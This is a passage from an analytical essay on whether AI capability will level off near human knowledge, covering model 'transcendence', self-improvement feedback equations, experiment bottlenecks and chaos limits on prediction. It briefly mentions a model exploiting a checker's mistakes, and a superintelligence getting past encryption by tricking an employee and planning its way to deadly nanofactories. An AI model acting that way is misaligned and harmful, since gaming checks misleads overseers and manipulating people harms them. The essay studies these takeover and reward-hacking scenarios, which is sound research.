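At a temperature of 1, the model in effect picks a player at random for each move. Its expected result is the average of what the players would achieve, which can't be higher than the best player's result. At a low temperature, the model usually picks the most popular move. Weak players often know the right move but blunder at different moments, so the most popular move is often better than the move any one of them would have made. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small number of positions in which a blunder would have badly hurt the player's chances.

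Voting doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains the failure of the model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player plays like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player compared with a 2,000-rated one. As evidence, they found less variety in the stronger group's moves, although they could measure variety only in positions that came up often.

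The gain shrank from about 500 points to 200 and then to nothing as the players got better, so voting seems to have its own limit. The models' small size could also explain why they stopped near 1,500, far below the best human players. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three ways for a model to outperform everyone it learned from:

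- *Skill denoising* is what happened in the chess experiment, where the errors of many people cancelled out.
- *Skill selection* means relying on each person in the area that person knows best. A chatbot that answers legal questions like a lawyer and questions about codes like a cryptographer knows more than either.
- *Skill generalisation* means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

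To test these, Abreu and colleagues invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the facts could not already be in any model's training data. They then simulated experts who each knew part of the network and wrote short paragraphs about it. With denoising, the model got over 80% right even when 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. Selection worked even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

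Generalisation was harder. The researchers tested this with two-step questions, such as where someone's teacher was born, when one expert knew who the teacher was and another knew the teacher's birthplace. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it answered over 60% correctly.

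Only generalisation could give a model knowledge that no human had, since the other two methods need somebody to have known the answer already. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found an example of such knowledge in the medical literature. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood, but nobody had connected the two findings and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model that had read every paper might find many more such connections.

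The phrase "the sum of what humans know" can mean the facts that people have recorded, or it can also include everything that follows from those facts. The difference is large in mathematics, where the usual axioms fit on a single page but most of what follows from them is unknown. Hartmann accepts that AI will produce many good hypotheses by combining existing knowledge, but he expects testing them to be slow. Proving a mathematical result, however, doesn't require laboratory work.

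The experiment is weak evidence that models can go far in this direction, since even a single two-step inference was difficult for the small model that Abreu and colleagues used. They also note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model learns to do something that nobody in its training data could do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, describes a related obstacle, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from concepts that humans have already formed, so they may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues think that overcoming the barrier may require models that learn by interacting with an environment.

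### What practice can add

Game-playing programs learned this way years ago. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of the board game Go and no human games. After playing against itself for three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero had a neural network that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used those suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to choose the moves the search found and to predict the winners of the games. The improved network then guided a better search, which produced better moves to learn from. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve in a similar way, by using extra compute to produce better answers and training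 the next model on them. They warn that naively training each model on the last one's output can make the models worse.

Hartmann knows about the success in Go and regards games as a special case, because a program plays in the same simulated world in which it trained. But the people who programmed the rules of Go didn't know most of what AlphaGo Zero learned from those rules. His claim that a simulation contains only what its makers put in holds for its rules but not for their consequences, which people may be unable to work out for themselves. The claim is much more convincing when the rules are wrong or incomplete. A self-driving car that trained on simulated streets without ice would learn nothing about driving on ice, and Hartmann notes that robots trained in simulations often fail in real life.

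Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and code. A model tries a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code or verifying a formal proof. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, works because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Suppose no book gives the factors of 8,051. If a model guesses 83 and 97, multiplying them confirms the guess, and developers can then train the model on that answer. In one sense the answer isn't new, because arithmetic determines it, but the model could not have read it anywhere.

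The amount of information that a checker supplies depends on how often the model succeeds. If its chance of success is p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail check yields the most information, one bit per attempt, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, an attempt yields only about 0.01 bits. A checker is useless on problems the model never solves, even by luck, because those attempts yield no information. Developers therefore have to supply problems just within the model's reach and move on to harder ones as it improves.

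Answers to many questions are hard to check. No program can test whether a historian has correctly explained the causes of a war, and the effects of a new law on poverty may take decades to appear. Human judges can score the answers, but they may not recognise one that is better than any they could produce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers are exploring whether they can train separate models to do the checking. Genewein and colleagues regard the general problem as unsolved. Without detailed feedback on general intelligence that still works above the human level, self-improvement may stall or degenerate. A model may also learn to exploit a checker's mistakes.

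David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the broader case for this kind of training in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They agree with Hartmann that human data is close to its limits in fields such as mathematics and coding, and conclude that AI should learn mainly from its own experience, by acting over long periods and observing the results. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

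For everyday tasks, Silver and Sutton propose rewards taken from measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. These measurements don't require a human to judge each piece of advice. But they arrive slowly and have many causes. A user's heart rate may improve because the user changed jobs, for example. They therefore provide a much worse training signal than a proof checker does.

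### Results beyond the human record

AI that learns from human data can sometimes solve problems that people have not. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose programs and then tests them automatically, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method, which dates from 1969, takes 49. Anyone can verify the new method with algebra.

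Epoch AI has assembled a harder test from 68 open problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them within the test's fixed budget, and reportedly five over all attempts. These success rates, 3% and 7%, are low, but mathematicians had failed to solve any of the problems.

Claims that an AI has discovered something new need checking against the literature as well as for errors. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. This was useful work, but it was skill selection and added nothing to what humans collectively knew.

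In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI cautioned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and decide whether the theorem is new and worth knowing. The number of discoveries could therefore be a good deal smaller than 722.

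Genewein and colleagues list the manuscripts among recent achievements and treat some of the others as provisional. For example, they include "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. A refutation that held up would overturn an assumption behind many results in computer science.

The best-known claim from biology in 2026 is harder to assess. Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen disputed how much credit Claude deserved. The New York Times reported the group's account that its members had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. If they are right, much of the discovery came from work they had not yet published. To judge what Claude contributed, one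 would have to know what the researchers told it, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without knowing where it came from.

The mathematical results are stronger evidence against Hartmann's reason for the ceiling than against the ceiling itself. He allowed for AI to exceed human knowledge by a factor of ten, and a few hundred new theorems add little to a literature of millions of papers. But if models can produce correct results that appear in no text and then learn from them, a shortage of human text can't be what stops AI in mathematics. Progress there could still level off if the remaining problems become harder faster than the models improve, or if the proofs become too long to search for.

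Outside mathematics, whether AI can learn beyond human data depends largely on how well people already understand the rules of a field. Chemists know the equations that govern molecules, and better approximations to them could give AI something like the rules of Go to practise with. No one has comparable equations for a living cell or an economy. Going beyond the human record there would require new observations, so progress would have to wait for people or machines to make them.

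## Whether slow experiments limit the height of growth or only its speed

Even an AI that had read everything would have to test its ideas in the world, and Hartmann thinks this will help stop it near the human level. A crop trial takes a season, no matter how clever the person who planned it. Discoveries also tend to get harder as a field matures, because researchers make the easy ones first. AI might therefore learn all it can from existing records and then advance only as fast as its experiments, learning less from each one than from the one before.

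Slow tests and harder discoveries could limit the speed of growth without limiting its height, because they stop growth only if the gains shrink quickly enough. The argument matters most for fields such as medicine and engineering, since the problem largely doesn't affect mathematics and code, where checking an answer is quick.

### How much harder discoveries have become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, contains the best-known measurements of research productivity. It compares the growth of various technologies with the amount of research behind it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the paper estimates that keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It found similar declines in research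 productivity in agriculture and medicine. For the US economy as a whole, it estimates that research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years.

Drug research is an extreme case. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Jack Scannell and colleagues described this trend in 2012 and called it Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law (the doubling of transistors). They blamed more cautious regulators and the need for a new drug to improve on the good drugs doctors can already prescribe, not only a shortage of good ideas.

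Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers, and new drugs kept arriving because companies spent more on each one. Discoveries in both industries came to require more research, but progress can continue at the same speed if the amount of research grows to match. AI might increase that amount enormously.

### The research equation

Charles Jones wrote down a simple model of this race between harder ideas and more researchers in 1995. It has since become the usual starting point for models of AI that improves itself:

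dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive that labour is.

The exponent λ describes how much faster research progresses when more people work at the same time. They sometimes duplicate each other's work, so λ is normally no more than 1. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

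The exponent β describes how much harder ideas get to find as A grows. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of A. If β is 2, the amount they add each year halves each time A doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), which is a straight line for β = 1 and a square root for β = 2. In both cases, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns of this form can never stop growth. He warns against reading much into that, because it follows from the simplicity of the formula, and a more flexible equation could easily have a ceiling.

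The result changes when AI does the research. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the computing power available to run AI researchers. Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now increases the labour that produces better software. With C fixed, the new exponent determines whether this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

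| 1 + λ − β | Which is larger | Growth of A | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β | Slower than exponential | Lengthens |
| Exactly 1 | Neither | Exponential | Stays the same |
| Above 1 | λ | Faster than exponential | Shortens |

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β−λ is ½, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. If β−λ is −1, each takes half as long, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and the model reaches infinity after two years.

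Ord cautions that this models a "labour explosion", since A measures how cheaply AI runs, not how intelligent it is. The distinction matters because even a vast number of copies of an early language model such as GPT-2 would be hopeless at research.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Growth would accelerate on a fixed supply of chips exactly when this ratio is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the other two intervals start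 at 0.73 and 0.38.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated what such returns would mean in practice. They averaged the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. But capping λ at 1 and keeping the same ratio of λ to β only increases the time from 17 months to about 23.

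The data are a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because counting only papers about language leaves out the ideas from other fields that language models depend on. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, each year OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input, as they assume, the returns are about 0.96.

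These estimates also come from years in which researchers had more and more chips for their experiments. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would multiply while the number of chips stayed nearly the same. Ho and Whitfill find that, under a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, this limit on chips cuts the returns to a third, which puts all of their estimates below 1.

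Another common formula assumes that researchers are even less able to replace experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows that with one setting of this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress only about 30 times as fast, because the number of chips would limit their experiments. That would still be about 30 years of progress at the original pace in one year.

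In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the same researchers list things that could end an acceleration early, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

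If the returns are below 1, AI on a fixed supply of chips can't sustain exponential growth by itself. In this model it can still improve without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad thinks that diminishing returns are a strong reason to reject the singularity hypothesis. According to a summary of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he first argues that exponential or faster growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim, which deserves very little confidence until somebody provides many excellent reasons for it. He then argues that ideas get harder to find, citing drug and agricultural research, and expects the same of AI. A machine that is 10% better at research won't find the next improvement any faster if that improvement is 20% harder to find.

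Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the main reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper argues that once AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Drug research is a poor guide here because better AI software produces more AI researchers, while a better drug doesn't produce more drug researchers. In the equation, Thorstad's examples show that β is positive, but an explosion requires only that λ be larger than β.

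The estimates are high enough to make rapid acceleration a serious possibility, but too uncertain to settle the dispute, and Thorstad can fairly say that nobody has met the burden of proof he sets. His doubts about the feedback have also held up so far, if the figure of 9% is roughly right.

But the hypothesis he attacks is about rapid growth. If AI took two centuries to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, with every step harder than the last, the singularity hypothesis would be false, but so would the claim that growth stops near human knowledge. The argument from harder ideas is therefore mainly about speed. Hartmann needs a stronger argument, because he claims that AI will level off.

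### Generation time

Ord makes the same distinction between height and speed when he analyses the most explosive kinds of growth. When the exponent in the research equation is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. He thinks this happens only because the equation unrealistically treats improvement as continuous. Real AI improves in steps, because a company must design, train and test each system before that system can help build the next one.

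He calls the time for one trip around this loop the *generation time*. If it can never fall below a month, there can be at most 120 generations in ten years. Each might be a huge improvement on the last, but 120 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth to infinity by a fixed date requires infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time has to approach zero.

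Infinitely many doublings of computer speed can fit into a finite time only if the time per doubling shrinks quickly enough. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems work on making computers faster and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years. If the times instead fell as 2, 1, ⅔, ½, and so on, each would still be shorter than the last, but their total would grow without limit.

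Ord proves that both of these conditions are needed for infinite growth by a fixed date, and that together they are enough:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability must add up to an infinite total.

He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The theorem is useful because it shows what is likely to end an acceleration. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI rewrites the software around it, but this affects only a small part of its ability and would probably soon stop helping. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can last three months or more.

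Once the generation time stops falling, growth is exponential if each generation improves capability by the same percentage and linear if each generation adds the same amount.

Adding more researchers, human or artificial, may not shorten the loop. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. AI experiments have the same problem, since some computations cannot start until earlier ones finish.

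Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks researchers could relax this limit by inventing better ways to divide up the work. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit won't slow an explosion at all. If they improve much more slowly, automation might make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell stresses that today's tools limit how much research effort people can use productively now, but need not limit progress permanently.

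### How an intelligence explosion could stop

Capability might also run into a true ceiling. Ord lists several places where this could happen:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unfair game and would find some things impossible to predict.
- *Intelligence for a given amount of resources.* AI might have the best possible algorithms and hardware but only one star to power them.
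- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may make poor use of the computing power it runs on.
- *Training data.* AI may lack information about many subjects, including skills that people can't put into words.
- *The starting point.* The first self-improving AI may have flaws that halt its progress before it reaches any of the other limits.

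Ord argues that an intelligence explosion could end far below the limits of intelligence itself, although people sometimes assume it would continue until a system was all-knowing or perfectly rational. He also argues that different explosions might end at different levels. A dampening effect may be negligible at first but grow until it cancels the improvements. For example, each new system might be so much more complicated than the last that making it work took all the available research effort.

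Slow experiments could help to limit AI capability temporarily. The data available to AI includes whatever it can collect during the intelligence explosion, but if the explosion lasts only a year, that year's experiments may add little. Capability would then level off for a while and start rising again as new results came in, so over twenty years slow experiments would have limited the speed of growth rather than its height.

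There is little evidence about how far away the true ceilings are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggests that once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches effective limits. That amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year in effective compute. The range comes from a simulation with assumed probabilities for its inputs, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that self-improvement may stop being self-sustaining before any ceiling is near, because research gets harder. Progress could still be rapid after that if something else drove it, such as more chips.

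Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI takes over from them and the generation time falls, and then continue at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time can fall no further. Capability would near its ceiling and level off only later.

### Fixed experiments and practical plateaus

Suppose the world's laboratories could never run more than a fixed number of experiments a year. If every experiment added the same amount to AI's knowledge, that knowledge would grow at a constant rate and eventually pass any level, including the human one. It could still grow without limit if later experiments added less, for instance if the second added half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. But if the gains fell faster, for instance to a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth of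 the first, the total would never exceed about 1.64 times what the first experiment added.

So Hartmann would have to show both that the gains shrink this quickly and that the resulting ceiling lies near what humans know. The figures for chips and drugs show neither. Human knowledge has grown through slow experiments and is still growing. An AI that had to wait for human laboratories might stay close to the sum of human knowledge, but that sum would keep rising.

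Hartmann could make the strong reply that growth can be too slow for the lack of a ceiling to matter to anyone alive. Suppose the research equation has a fixed number of researchers and β = 2, and A starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 a year. A then reaches 10 after about 50 years and 100 after about 5,000. It never stops growing, but anyone planning for the next few decades could treat 10 as the ceiling.

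The reply depends on how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If human knowledge grew by 4% a year, it would take about 59 years to grow tenfold and pass the upper end of Hartmann's range. If research ran ten times as fast, it would take about six years. The difference would also greatly affect how long people have to respond.

A rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, shows how the slow parts of research limit the speed-up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

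1 / (1 − f + f/S)

With f = 0.4 and S = 90, the overall speedup is about 1.65. Even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. The 59 years would shrink to about 35, which supports Hartmann's reply. But if AI could speed up 90% of the work, the limit would be a tenfold speedup.

The fraction isn't fixed, as Duraisamy recognises when he calls the analysis simplistic. AI could plan experiments that rule out more hypotheses at once, or use good simulations to discard most of the bad ideas before anybody tests them. Robots could run laboratories through the night. Other delays are much harder to avoid. A trial to find out whether a drug causes cancer after 20 years has to last 20 years, unless researchers find an early sign they can trust.

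The answer will therefore vary between fields. Benjamin Jones, another economist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. A plateau lasting decades is plausible for research on human ageing, where the subjects live for decades, but much less so for battery chemistry, where a test may take days or weeks.

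### Bottlenecks outside AI research

Faster AI research may not bring faster progress in everything else. Some forecasters expect AI to invent molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two of taking over AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that AI would rapidly become much better than human experts. But it criticises forecasts that assume such inventions would quickly follow, because hardly anyone has worked out how difficult they are.

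Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI that will develop it, and then estimate the time or resources required. These assumptions might include how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control. The only public example Epoch AI knows of is a study by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He calculated that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. If he is right, physical work is not always slow, but nobody has built the system.

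Calculations like this have sometimes been right long before anyone could test them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose examples like this one because they succeeded. Tsiolkovsky showed on paper that such rockets were possible, but engineers then spent decades building and testing them. An AI might have done the calculation in seconds, so how much sooner the rocket would have flown depends on how much of the building and testing the AI could have avoided.

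Nobody can model a superintelligence in detail, so Epoch AI suggests starting by imagining a billion AI workers, each as good as the best human experts. If these workers could develop a technology within a few years, much smarter systems presumably could too. If not, smarter systems might still develop it by using fewer experiments, but a forecaster who expects the technology soon would have to explain how.

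## Whether an unpredictable world limits what more intelligence can do

Hartmann's last argument would apply even if AI overcame every limit on its data and experiments. He describes the world as a random, complex system in which small changes can have massive effects. People can't predict the weather more than three days ahead, he writes, and an AI 1,000 times smarter couldn't either, because it wouldn't know the full state of the atmosphere. He argues that its plans would lose their value as quickly as a weather forecast does. He therefore expects AI's power to level off even if its intelligence keeps growing.

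The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* presents a more extreme version of the argument, in which an unstoppable AI would by definition have to predict the future accurately, which quantum theory may make impossible. That definition is too demanding, since people have built empires without being able to predict next month's weather. Hartmann's argument requires only that some important things be unpredictable for any intelligence and that power depend on predicting them.

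### Chaos and longer forecasts

The first of these claims has good support. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base it on chaos theory, which studies systems where uncertainty grows exponentially. They wrote the post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. If an error starts at size e₀ and doubles every d days, it reaches e₀ · 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, which happens after

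T = d · log₂(E/e₀)

days. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds d · log₂(1,000), or about ten doubling times. If errors double every day, a five-day forecast becomes a 15-day forecast, and reaching 25 days takes another thousandfold improvement. Heninger and Johnson add that precision can't improve forever, because heat and quantum effects make the smallest details uncertain.

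Pinball is an extreme case. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper, so an error the size of an atom grows as large as a bumper in 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, a player who could see the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely would let the player predict only eight or nine more.

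The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody knows what the temperature in Paris will be on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

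Hartmann's figure of three days is much too low. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model many times from slightly different starting states to estimate how likely different outcomes are. In 2024, its temperature forecasts for the air above Europe remained at least 25% better than a reference forecast out to more than ten days ahead.

AI has since extended forecasts a little further. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, whereas traditional models solve the equations of physics. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) puts the AI models about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that ECMWF's own AI models typically reduce medium-range errors by 5–15%. Google's newest model produces a fresh 15-day forecast every hour from satellite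 images about an hour old. Its developers, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), claim in *WeatherNext 3* that it is the best of its kind.

The theoretical limit is not much further away. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual figure of two weeks to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model, in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are somewhat higher. One study found that reducing today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations that start with almost no error, errors stop growing after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them, and by then the forecast has lost its value.

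The formula overestimates T for the atmosphere, because the smallest errors there grow fastest. An error in a single thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to larger weather systems. Each halving of the starting error therefore adds less time than the last, and the total gain may be finite, like the sum of Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

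AI weather models don't reproduce this effect, and that may be why they forecast so well. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both facts to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The models learn how those processes affect large weather systems without learning how quickly errors in them grow. The version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days, but the version with one-hour steps was skilful for only 2.0. Shorter steps give errors more chances to build up, but the researchers saw a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical system, where training on every scale made forecasts of the large-scale variables about seven times worse.

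Estimates of such limits can be wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They adjusted the starting conditions of an AI model called GraphCast until its output matched the weather that had followed. This reduced errors at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days. But making these adjustments required knowing the later weather. The same starting conditions reduced errors by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to make a real forecast.

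On present evidence, a far more intelligent AI might extend useful daily weather forecasts from about ten days to two or three weeks. Hartmann underestimates present forecasts, but he is right that a thousandfold gain in intelligence would increase their range by far less than a thousandfold.

### Problems with too many possibilities

Other problems contain no uncertainty but have too many possible answers to check. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities can choose among about 60 quadrillion routes. The Held–Karp algorithm, published in 1962, finds the shortest in roughly 400 million steps. But the number of steps slightly more than doubles with each extra city, so a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about nine more cities in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this kind of rapid growth in the hardest cases, though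 nobody has proved it.

In practice, people rarely need the perfect answer. If a delivery company's routes are already within 2% of the shortest possible, even a superintelligence can shorten them by no more than 2%.

Encryption is different, because a nearly correct key is useless. If someone has to try a good cipher's keys one by one, a computer a thousand times faster lets them crack keys only about ten bits longer in the same time, and modern keys often have 256 bits. A superintelligence might never break such a cipher, but it could still read the messages by finding a bug in the software or tricking an employee into revealing a password.

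### Perfect play and perfect intelligence

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares pinball with noughts and crosses and with chess. Most people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no one can compute it, and machines have played better than the best human since 1997.

Today's top chess programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers often make them start from unbalanced ones. The draws suggest that the programs are close to the best possible results, but they still have a large advantage over humans. Under the usual rating formula, a program rated 700 points above the world champion would score about 98% against him. A limit on performance keeps the stronger player's advantage small only if the weaker player is also near that limit.

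Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether intelligence in general has a maximum. He uses a measure that he and Shane Legg had defined as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count most. The score lies between 0 and 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly, so real agents can only approach that score.

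Hutter writes that, at face value, this bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible. But he adds that a tiny difference near the top might still decide who wins a contest, as a split second does in many sports. The bound also depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers had noticed with other measures. Rescaling a score I to 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new scale has no maximum. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

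The more important question for safety is where humans are on the scale. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but can't rule it out. The measure has a maximum because its definition caps the total reward, so the existence of a maximum isn't evidence that humans are near it.

### Acting without long forecasts

Hartmann's second claim, that power depends on predicting the unpredictable, is much weaker, though it does rule out some stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with deadly nanofactories. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because chaos would disrupt it.

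Most plans allow for corrections. An error that doubles every day grows about a billionfold in 30 days if nobody corrects it. If someone reduces it to its original size every day, it never more than doubles, and with hourly corrections it never grows by more than about 3%. Frequent correction can replace long forecasts, provided the agent has up-to-date measurements and enough control over the system. Frequent correction also favours an AI that observes and reacts faster than people do.

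An agent can also avoid unpredictable situations. AI Impacts notes that a pinball player can aim away from the most chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way. Another, on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argued similarly that an AI asked for plans could propose ones that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

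Where uncertainty remains, an agent can prepare for several outcomes, and Hartmann himself expects AI to make better guesses and more alternative plans than people. Even a small advantage adds up if the agent can use it often. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet may lose money on any given day, but has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal bets.

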